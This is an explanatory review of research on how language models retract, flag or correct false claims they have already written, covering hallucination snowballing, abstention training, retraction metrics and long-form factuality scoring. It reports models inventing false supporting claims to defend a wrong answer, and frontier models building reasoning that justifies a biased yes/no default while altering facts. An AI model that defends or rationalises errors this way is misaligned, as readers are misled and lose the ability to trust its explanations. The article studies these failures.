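# Retracting or Flagging a False Claim Partway Through a Language Model's Answer

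## What it means for a model to take back a claim

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Such models often state false things as fact, and a false or unsupported claim stated this way is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

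One remedy is to train models to say "I don't know" in such cases. But some false claims will still get through, and it matters whether the model then builds on the claim, marks it as doubtful or takes it back. Learning to say "I don't know" before an answer may or may not help a model back out of one it has begun, depending on how these models write.

### Writing one token at a time

The unit of writing is the token, a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

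P(t₁, …, t_T) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_T | t₁, …, t_T₋₁)

In the notation P(next token | prefix), the prefix is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. When the model calculates this probability, it uses a false sentence in the prefix the same way it uses a true one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes some errors to this, since the model takes its own earlier output as input and the mistake carries forward.

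A language model generates text by adding words and cannot delete those it has already written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, call this a limitation of text generation "almost by definition". A model therefore takes back a claim as a speaker does, by leaving the wrong words in place and retracting them in later ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a distribution over next words. Writing token by token therefore does not by itself explain why models err.

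Unlike ordinary language models, some models can delete or replace text they have already written. Zhang, Chi and their co-authors trained two small models to emit a reset token. When a model emits this token, the surrounding software discards everything written before it. The reader does not see the discarded text, but it stays in the model's context while the model writes a replacement. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained models to write through cursor actions, including delete. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, and one of them, LLaDA2.1, can overwrite tokens it has already filled in. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes turning suspect tokens back into blanks instead, so that a bad guess does not distort the next one.

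### Five ways to go on

Take an invented botanist, Agnes Thorvald, a native of Dundee, and a model two sentences into her biography:

> Agnes Thorvald was a Scottish botanist who catalogued the mosses of the Cairngorms. She was born in Aberdeen in 1871.

"Aberdeen" is now in the prefix, the text the model continues from. Commitment is the point at which a written claim becomes part of that text; the word doesn't imply resolve on the model's part. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes the same thing with yes-or-no questions. After a model writes "Yes", the need for coherence leads it to justify that answer, sometimes with further false claims that it can recognise as false when asked about them separately. The paper calls this hallucination snowballing. The biography can continue in five ways.

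| The model | Its third sentence | What becomes of "Aberdeen" |
|---|---|---|
| defends the claim | "The Aberdeen parish register records her baptism that spring." | Stands, with invented support |
| carries on | "She left her native city at eighteen to study in Edinburgh." | Stands, as a premise for more |
| flags it | "Her birthplace is uncertain and worth checking." | Stands, marked as doubtful |
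| retracts it | "That is wrong: she was not born in Aberdeen." | Withdrawn, with nothing in its place |
| corrects it | "That is wrong: she was born in Dundee, not Aberdeen." | Withdrawn and replaced |

A retraction is an unprompted statement, in the same answer, that a claim just made is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses nearly this definition and counts a retraction whether or not a right answer follows. A correction is a retraction that also supplies a replacement claim, which can itself be false. If a model writes "She was born in Perth, not Aberdeen" about someone born in neither city, it has successfully retracted the first claim but failed to correct it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to repair its hallucinations and built separate graders for retractions and corrections, because a successful correction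 has to identify the mistake and also replace it with a specific true claim.

A flag is weaker than a retraction or correction because it marks a claim as doubtful without withdrawing it. A reader who needs a birthplace will still use Aberdeen. A flag can appear with the claim ("born, probably, in Aberdeen") or after it, whereas a retraction or correction can only come after.

Abstention means declining to make a claim in the first place, either for a whole question or for one part of an answer. The model might say it cannot write about Thorvald, or it might write about the mosses and leave out the birthplace. Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom abstain because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Abstention training tries to teach a model to decline where it is likely to be wrong.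 In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), for instance, the researchers had a model draft biographies, checked each statement against Wikipedia, deleted the wrong ones and trained the model on what was left. For mathematics, where each step depends on the one before, they replaced everything from the first wrong step onwards with "Unsure from here".

Some researchers use the word abstention more widely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so the flag in the table would qualify. That definition suits a survey of cautious behaviour in general, but it blurs the distinction that matters for backing out, between withholding a claim and doubting one already written.

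Real continuations do not always fit the five rows. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's worked solution and let the model continue. Often it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, which they call silent bypass. In the biography, this would be a third sentence about Thorvald's Dundee childhood, which would leave the reader with two birthplaces and no indication of which is wrong.

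Telling bypass from correction is hard. Jia and Mu had another language model sort the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the planted error. Across four wordings of the instructions, the share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators working from written definitions were much more consistent, agreeing on 97% of a sample of 500 that also included continuations that had followed the error. When they disagreed with the study's own labels, they usually chose bypass where the study had chosen self-correction. A published rate of "self-correction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how explicit the admission had to be.

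### Retraction and revision on request

A user who writes "Are you sure?" changes the task by adding to the prefix a request to judge the answer, and perhaps a hint that something is wrong with it. The model's reply is then revision on request, which needs to be treated separately from retraction because, as Yang and Jia note, users may not think to ask.

A program can also prompt a model to reconsider a claim. In the system that Prasad and colleagues built, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to flag likely hallucinations. When it flags one, the software opens a separate context and prompts the model to choose between "maintain", "retract" and "correct". The software can then insert the result into the original answer, where it looks just like a retraction the model started on its own.

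The same goes for *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an influential form of abstention training. Its main version trains a model to give an answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In use, the software appends a fixed question about whether the answer was accurate, and the model adds this flag in reply.

Models have a mixed record of revising their answers on request. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) surveys earlier studies and concludes that asking a model to fix its work within the same context is "unreliable at best and harmful at worst", and it recommends a fresh session. Even if models revised well on request, that would not show whether they ever retract a claim unasked.

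### Retraction recall and precision

Two ratios measure how well a model retracts:

Retraction recall = wrong claims retracted ÷ all wrong claims

Retraction precision = wrong claims retracted ÷ all claims retracted

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies, 40 with a wrong birthplace and 60 with a right one. It retracts 12 birthplaces, of which 10 were wrong and 2 were right. Its recall is 10/40, or 25%, and its precision is 10/12, or about 83%. Yang and Jia measured similar recall (26%) and precision (90%) for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on requests such as naming a politician born in New York City.

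A model that follows every birthplace with "That is wrong" catches all 40 errors, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 40%, the share of birthplaces that were wrong to begin with, because it also retracts the 60 true ones. The reader learns nothing from these retractions, since they follow every claim whether or not it is true. Precision alone is just as easy to game. A model that retracts one glaring error and leaves the other 39 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%.

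How much precision is enough depends on what a false alarm costs. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, put numbers on this with mathematics problems. Theron cut solutions off partway, inserted a tag giving the model's confidence as either 10% or 95%, and let the model finish. After a wrong step, the low tag raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of correct final answers from 10.6% to 20.8%, a gain of 10.2 points. After a sound step it lowered the rate from 81.8% to 68.8%, a loss of 13 points, because the model threw out good work. If p is the share of doubted steps that really are wrong, doubt pays only when

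p × 10.2 > (1 − p) × 13.0

which works out at p above 56%. The same sum gives about 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Mistral-7B, so no single level of precision is good enough for every model.

### Not knowing and not acting

When a model leaves "Aberdeen" uncorrected, it may lack the correct information, in which case it never produces "Dundee" however the question is phrased. Or it may contain the information but fail to use it, in which case it answers "Dundee" when asked in a fresh session where Thorvald was born, but doesn't correct the error while writing the biography. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) explains that missing knowledge calls for a more capable model, while unused knowledge calls for different training or an intervention as the model writes. Tsui's simplest example is the sum 1 + 1. When "The answer is 3" was planted in the model's own turn, it stopped without correcting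 the error. It immediately flagged the error when the same words appeared in the user's message, so missing knowledge of arithmetic can't explain the earlier failure.

Theory gives some reason to expect that models have knowledge they don't use when writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging whether text is valid, when its own probabilities serve as the test. In this sense, producing valid text is harder than judging it, so a model could well write claims that it would reject if shown them. The theorem does not guarantee this, and it does not show whether a model applies any such test to the sentence it has just written.

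Whether a model "knows" that a claim is false also depends on when it is tested. Yang and Jia found models that answered the checking questions correctly in a separate exchange, but whose internal state just after writing the wrong name mostly did not indicate that it was wrong. Such a model has stored the fact but fails to use it when it would be useful, which fits neither explanation neatly.

Theron's evidence also points towards a failure to notice. Across 2,017 reasoning errors by four open models, the average confidence they stated at the wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, hardly different from sound steps, even though the models did make repairs when doubt came from outside. Theron's design cannot rule out that a stated percentage may be a poor measure of what the model has registered internally. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but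 corrected only 26.8%, so noticing an error was clearly not enough for it to make a correction. A Claude model detected only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, perhaps because working through a problem again can fix an answer without the model detecting the error.

Abstention training targets the choice a model makes just before writing "Aberdeen", when it can still leave out the birthplace and the text so far contains nothing false. If every wrong statement has been removed from the training examples, as in HALT, they never include a false claim followed by a sentence taking it back. The model then gets no practice at taking back a false claim, which is the only option left once it has made one.

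## Asking a model about its own errors in a fresh session

Asking a model about its own false claim in a fresh session, where the earlier answer cannot influence the reply, can show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and didn't use it. Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in spring 2023, on models that are now several generations old, and published an extended version in 2024.

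### Three sets of yes/no questions

They wrote three sets of 500 questions:

- **Primes.** Is a given number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always "Yes".
- **Senators.** Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed, so the right answer was always "No".
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The right answer was always "No".

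The questions were chosen so that wrong answers would be easy to check. When a model wrongly answers that a number isn't prime, it usually gives factors as proof, and when it wrongly answers that a senator existed, it gives a name.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) began 98.40% of its answers with the token "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 95.67% that way. ChatGPT was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. Whenever a model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. The researchers took the supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of these claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%.

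When GPT-4 was asked whether 9,677 is prime, it began its answer with "No", although the number is prime. To justify that answer it needed factors, and it wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685. In a separate session, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

When GPT-4 wrote "No", it had not yet written a factor to check. It could use the knowledge that 13 does not divide 9,677 only after it had written "13", when it was too late to abstain. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 retract its answer in a few cases, but they do not give a rate.

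Some wrong answers came from missing knowledge. GPT-4 falsely claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and in the new session it added that he had graduated in 1917. Zhang and colleagues do not count such cases as snowballing.

The results behind these averages differ widely between the sets. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions the model got wrong, and the second is the percentage of those wrong answers for which it later rejected its own supporting claim. The extended version added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and a rerun of GPT-4 in March 2024.

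| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 67.8 / 36.9 | 30.6 / 68.6 | 82.0 / 96.6 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 74.8 / 92.5 | 87.0 / 74.3 | 88.4 / 94.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 49.6 / 86.7 | 53.0 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 97.3 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8 / 96.8 | 52.6 / 90.1 | 76.2 / 93.4 |

### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to two causes in combination. Models tend to answer before explaining, as people often do in the text models are trained on, and some questions need more calculation than a model can do before its first word. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Checking by hand whether 9,677 is prime means trying the 25 primes below 98, and finding a route between cities means following one flight after another. A model that must answer such a question in one token will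 sometimes get it wrong and then have to explain the wrong answer.

The argument about calculation rests on a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about the limits of what a transformer can compute in a single step. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, testing primality and finding routes exceed those limits, but only for inputs above a certain size. Zhang and colleagues do not show that numbers under 20,000 or a map of 12 flights are large enough. They also apply the theorem only to the prime and flight questions. The senator questions require recall, and GPT-4 got 87% of them wrong, so a limit on calculation can't be the whole explanation.

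A limit on calculation also does not explain why the models scored so badly. A model that could not work out the answer and guessed at random would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right about a sixth of the time, so something biased it towards the wrong word.

### Reasoning first, and other remedies

If the errors come from committing to an answer too early, reasoning first should reduce them. Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60.13% to 9.40% and GPT-4's from 83.40% to 3.87%. It had no overall effect on Llama-2-70B-chat, which still got two thirds of the questions wrong.

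Snowballing persisted in the remaining failures. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers across the three sets, and in 55 of them it had supported the error with a claim that it rejected in a new session. In one flight problem, ChatGPT miscounted the flights leaving a city, listed one that did not exist, and then used that flight for the next step of its route. When a model writes out its steps, it commits to claims before it reaches an answer, and each step is another chance to commit to a false one.

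The errors returned when Zhang and colleagues asked harder questions that combined three problems into one, such as which of North Carolina, Minnesota and Florida had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 got 56.87% of these wrong. If it had failed each part independently at its earlier rates, it would have got only about 11% wrong. When the researchers inspected the outputs, they found the models again committing to answers before working them out.

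Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. Temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's error rate only from 83.40% to 81.67%. If "Yes" and "No" had been close to equally probable, the random picks would have pulled the rate towards 50%, so GPT-4 must have given the wrong opening word a much higher probability. A system that abstained only when the first word was uncertain would probably have caught few of these errors. Beam search, which tracks several candidate answers and chooses the most probable overall, did not change Llama-2-70B-chat's average error rate, as it led to fewer errors on primes but more on senators.

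### A default answer could cause the first error

Every question in a set has the same right answer, so accuracy on that set doesn't show whether a model works out the answer or says the same thing every time. On the primes, a model would score 100% by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite.

GPT-4 seems to have behaved much like this on a similar test. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March 2023 and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an analysis of the same test, added 500 composite numbers from the same range. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the score fell mostly because the default answer had changed. The March version did better in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT’s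 Behavior Shifts Over Time*, scoring 84% on a mix of primes and composites. The June version scored 51%, about what a constant answer would score on an even mix. The composites in the other analysis had no factor below 30, which makes them harder to spot and may account for some of the difference.

These results also cast doubt on the step-by-step remedy. The prompts in that test asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the March version would list the possible factors, state that none divided the number, and conclude that it was prime, all without doing any division. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in April and May 2023, probably on that same version, and noticed that some right answers came with invalid reasoning. So on the primes, the instruction may have only changed the model's default answer from "not prime" to "prime", which happened to be right every time. The perfect scores on senators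 are doubtful for the same reason, since a model that always answered "No" would also have scored perfectly.

A single preferred word cannot explain all three sets, because the typical wrong answer is "No" for primes and "Yes" for senators and flights. The default would have to depend on the type of question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) provides newer evidence that defaults work this way. It tested 15 frontier models and found yes/no biases tied to the wording of the question. The models built reasoning to support the biased answer, sometimes changing the facts between two versions of a question.

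A default answer would change the explanation of the first error, but the snowballing would remain. GPT-4 still wrote 13 × 745 = 9,677 to support its answer and then rejected 13 as a factor afterwards.

### A lean towards "No" could look like recognition

The check in the new session has a similar weakness. Every claim that counts towards the recognition rate is false, so a model that said "No" to everything would appear to recognise all its errors. The check lacks a control set of true claims. For the example above, the control question could be "Is 9,685 divisible by 13?", where the right answer is "Yes".

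A fairer measure of recognition would be:

Discrimination = share of false claims rejected − share of true claims rejected

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorisations, but they don't report how often it rejected true ones. Both rates are needed to judge how well it can tell the two apart. If it would have rejected 10% of true factorisations, the gap between the rates would be 82.5 percentage points and the finding would stand. A 90% rejection rate would reduce the gap to 2.5 points and leave almost nothing to explain.

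Later models do have such leanings. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models English legal texts to classify and compared a choice between two labels with a yes/no version of the same question. The yes/no wording raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed, so that "No" meant agreement, "No" still became more common in four of the five models. But the pattern did not hold in German or Polish, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "Yes" and others to "No". So no single correction would work for Zhang and colleagues' figures, and each model would need its own control.

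This objection applies most strongly to the prime-number questions, where a preference for "No" would produce both the original error ("No, it is not prime") and its apparent recognition ("No, 13 is not a factor"). The measure is also unstable. ChatGPT rejected 36.9% of its false factorisations in 2023 and 99.4% in March 2024. It may have got much better at division or started saying "No" more often.

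The flight results are more convincing. The wrong answer is "Yes" and the correct reply to the check is "No", so a preference for one word cannot explain both, and the prompt contains the information needed for the check. In one example, GPT-4 proposed a route of five flights. Four were on the list, but it had invented the one from city K to city G, which it rejected in the new session. Real flights like the other four could have served as the missing control, but the researchers did not report how often the models wrongly rejected them. The senator checks also included some true claims. GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire before denying that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. A few examples like this suggest that the model was not answering "No" to every check, but they do not establish how often it wrongly rejects true claims.

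### What else changes in a fresh session

A new session removes the earlier commitment to the claim, but it also changes the task, because the researchers pick out the one claim that matters and ask directly whether it is true. When a model is in the middle of an answer, nobody points out which claim to check.

Isolating a claim probably makes it much easier for a model to tell that the claim is false. *The Hallucination Snowball* planted 346 false facts in a chain of four AI agents writing financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at the first stage, when they were still raw figures, but only 50.9% at the last, after the agents had worked them into finished prose. The gap that Zhang and colleagues found between writing and checking may therefore be partly due to how plainly the check states the claim.

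Their design also cannot show that the opening word caused the false explanation, which would require changing that word and holding everything else constant. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) did something close to this, putting a "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn and measuring how its answer to a related question shifted. The shifts make the causal claim more plausible, though the questions were matters of judgement, such as whether chess is a sport.

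### Newer models and Cross-Context Review

Later studies have mostly repeated only half of the design. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on Zhang and colleagues' three tasks, with prompts that told them to give the yes or no first. It counted wrong answers but did not ask the models about their supporting claims in a new session. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on more recent models, but kept the earlier answer in the prompt throughout. The March 2024 rerun, in which GPT-4 got 75.9% of the questions wrong and rejected 93.4% of its supporting claims, appears to be the latest result from the full design. It is unknown whether current models would show the same gap on these questions.

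The most direct recent comparison of the two settings is *Cross-Context Review*, which Song Tae-Eun released in March 2026 and later corrected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then inserted five errors into each piece, 150 in all, and reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

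Precision and recall here measure how well the reported problems match the inserted errors, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Song calculated all three for each review, then averaged each one across reviews.

| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with the piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
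| New session, with the original request as well | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the new session, based on the first of three runs, the only one in which the new session scored highest. Song later found that 92% of the problem descriptions in one original-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, still quotes the original claim.

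Reviews in a new session were clearly better than second reviews in the original session (p = 0.004), so anyone who wants a second review should probably start a new session for it. However, the comparison is confounded by language, because the new-session reviews were mostly in English and the others were in Korean, while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

Recall was slightly higher in the original session than in a new one. If having written the text made a model blind to its errors, it should have found fewer of them in the original session. The model also found much the same errors in both. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap between reviews as the share of problems found by either review that were found by both. The overlap was 59.9% between original-session and new-session reviews, and 52.2% between repeated new-session reviews. Switching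 to another model, GPT-5.4, lowered it to 46.1%. Changing the reviewer seems to have affected which errors were found more than changing the session did.

This is weak evidence that commitment no longer matters, because the experiment may not have involved any. The errors were inserted in separate sessions, and the specified prompt pasted the altered piece into the user's message even for the original-session review. Under that prompt, Claude was reviewing errors in the user's turn, where models catch them more readily than in their own. Song has no record of the exact prompts those sessions received. Claude also revised only on request, and even in the best condition it missed nearly three quarters of the inserted errors.

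Most factual answers differ from both of these experiments. When writing a biography, the model does not open with a verdict that it then has to defend, and it is not given a finished draft to check. False claims still seem to lead to more false claims in such prose. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found this in newer open models.

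## Tracking errors through long factual answers

False claims become more common towards the end of a long answer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people, and all three made more errors in the later parts. The paper gives two likely reasons. Models tend to begin with facts that appear often in their training data, such as nationality and profession, and then move on to rarer ones. Early errors may also lead to later ones.

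Whether retracting a false claim helps prevent later errors depends on which explanation is right. If one false claim causes the next, a model that retracts the first might avoid the others. If later claims are simply harder, a retraction addresses only one error, and the model would do better to stop sooner or leave out what it doesn't know.

### How researchers score a long answer

To measure accuracy in prose, researchers split an answer into short claims and check each one. In FActScore, a language model breaks each sentence into statements that carry one piece of information each, and a second model checks every statement against Wikipedia. The score is a simple ratio:

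Factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

ChatGPT scored 58.3% when human annotators did the checking. The score excludes biographies that a system declined to write, so refusing never lowers it.

SAFE, a later scorer described in *HalluLens* (2025), checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting sentences, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone and drops any that seem irrelevant. The scorer introduced in that paper, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could settle. Its extraction model reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and at most one after. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran VeriScore with GPT-5.

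A claim that VeriScore labels unsupported is not always false. When annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55% of them, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. True but obscure details are harder to confirm online, and this alone could make the later parts of an answer look less accurate.

### How the scorers treat a retraction

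None of these procedures has a step that removes a claim when a later sentence withdraws it. FActScore splits one sentence at a time, so it would extract "She was born in Aberdeen" even if the next sentence is "That is wrong." SAFE uses the same splitting instructions, and its relevance check would probably keep the claim because a birthplace is relevant to a biography. VeriScore also gives its extracting model the next sentence, so the model could catch a retraction there, but that sentence is included to clarify references such as pronouns. A retraction two sentences later would not be in the text the model receives.

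How a retraction scores depends on its wording. "That is wrong" contains no fact to check, so it probably would not affect the score. "She was not born in Aberdeen" is a claim, but reference works rarely list the places where someone was not born, so the checker may find no support for it. Something similar happened in the FActScore data, where one system wrote that little information was available about a man named Zamfir Arbore and the annotators marked the statement as unsupported.

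Suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine true and one false. SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with recall into an F1 score, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 100%. With K set to 10, the possible scores are:

| What happens to the false claim | Supported ÷ all | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stands | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% | 90% |
| The model retracts it, and the retraction counts for nothing | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% | 90% |
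| The model retracts it, and the retraction counts as unsupported | 9 ÷ 11 | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| The model corrects it, and the replacement is true | 10 ÷ 11 | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| The model never makes it | 9 ÷ 9 | 100% | 94.7% |

Leaving the false claim out raises precision by ten points, while correcting it raises precision by less than one. The correction scores slightly higher on F1, but only because the target is ten claims. With a target of nine, the omission scores 100% and the correction 95.2%. Training a model to raise its precision score therefore encourages it to abstain and gives it almost no reward for taking a claim back.

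Splitting a statement into separate claims can also make errors look more connected than they are. SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, three neighbouring claims would be false because of one mistake.

FActScore's annotators had a label, "irrelevant", which they used partly for facts that only elaborate on an earlier false one. For example, one biography wrongly listed a television programme among Ylona Garcia's appearances, and the annotators labelled the accompanying statement that it was a television programme "irrelevant". For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the results were supported facts, 27.5% were unsupported, 8.3% were irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3), so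 it counts irrelevant facts as failures. Nearly all the irrelevant facts depended on an earlier error, and they make up 23% of ChatGPT's failures.

### Testing three explanations on GPT-4o

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate the possible causes. They built a scorer that checks each claim against Wikipedia and then runs a Google search for anything Wikipedia does not support. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

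GPT-4o's precision declined slightly as its answers got longer. When it wrote biographies of the same 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. On 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

If errors cause further errors, false claims should cluster. The researchers coded each claim as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value correlates with the value a given number of claims earlier. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

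They also altered the first sentence of each biography to make it false and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. These alterations cut the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.5%, while precision for everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

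This is a mild test of error propagation, because few facts in a biography depend on an exact date of birth, and 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were still true. A false profession would be a stronger test, since much more of a biography depends on the person's profession.

**Long context.** To test whether models lose accuracy simply because they have more text to take into account, the researchers had GPT-4o write a section on the person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section's precision stayed between 92% and 93% when the first section grew from about 100 words to more than 400. The longer first sections would also have contained more errors, so this result counts somewhat against error propagation too.

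A model may use its most reliable knowledge first and then guess to fill the remaining space. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two, balancing the topics across prompts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the two-topic answers. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. They conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the decline in accuracy over long answers.

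The topic experiment supports that conclusion, but its result could also come from errors propagating within a topic. An early mistake in 400 words about someone's childhood can affect twice as much related text as it could if the answer switched to their career halfway through. The long-context test doesn't rule this out either, because the section it scored was always on a new topic.

One of the paper's examples fits the conclusion poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word version had given the date as February 2010. GPT-4o could apparently produce a better date, so it had not run out of knowledge on this point.

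### Error rates from start to finish in larger models

Chakrabarti emphasizes propagation much more. The study covers three families of open models, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Claude extracted and checked the claims using web search. A statistical model then estimated how the error rate changed from the start of a typical answer to the end.

The paper's headline result is that this decline grows up to 39-fold with model size, but the figure compares relative increases. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, while a rise from 60% to 70% counts as only 17%. Larger models start with fewer errors, so the same number of extra errors gives them a larger relative increase. Multiplying out the published figures for LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, gives approximate absolute rates:

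| Qwen3 model | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% |

Larger models make fewer errors at both the start and the end of their answers. The 32B model is more accurate at the end than the 1.7B model is at the start. The error rate rises most, in percentage points, for the 4B model.

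Comparing increases in percentage points can also mislead, because a model that starts with a 63% error rate has less room to get worse. Odds, the ratio of false claims to true ones, avoid this problem. From the start of an answer to the end, the odds of an error multiply by about 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4B and 8B models, 2.2 for the 14B and 3.1 for the 32B. The smallest model therefore declines less, but there is no steady trend above 4B. The evidence that the decline grows with model size is stronger on biographies, where the 32B model's error rate rises from 13.8% to about 45%, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. Neither result means that the larger model is less reliable overall.

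### False claims that follow false claims

Chakrabarti also compared the claims that followed a false claim with those that followed a true one. In Qwen3-0.6B, 80% were false after a false claim and 74% after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. In Qwen3-8B, the rates were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio rose with each increase in model size between the two.

Here too, the ratio rises partly because larger models make fewer errors. The gap between the two rates was 6 points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 points in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, so by this measure clustering hardly changes above 1.7B.

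These figures cover only answers that contain both true and false claims, to exclude topics on which a model gets almost everything wrong. With all answers included, the 8B model's ratio is 2.85, so uneven topic difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the raw clustering. The restriction does not control for difficult passages within an answer. A biography may move from a famous career to an obscure childhood, where several claims in a row are hard for the same reason.

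On clustering, the results are closer to those for GPT-4o than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In a simple chain where each claim's chance of error depends only on the claim before it:

Autocorrelation = P(false | previous false) − P(false | previous true)

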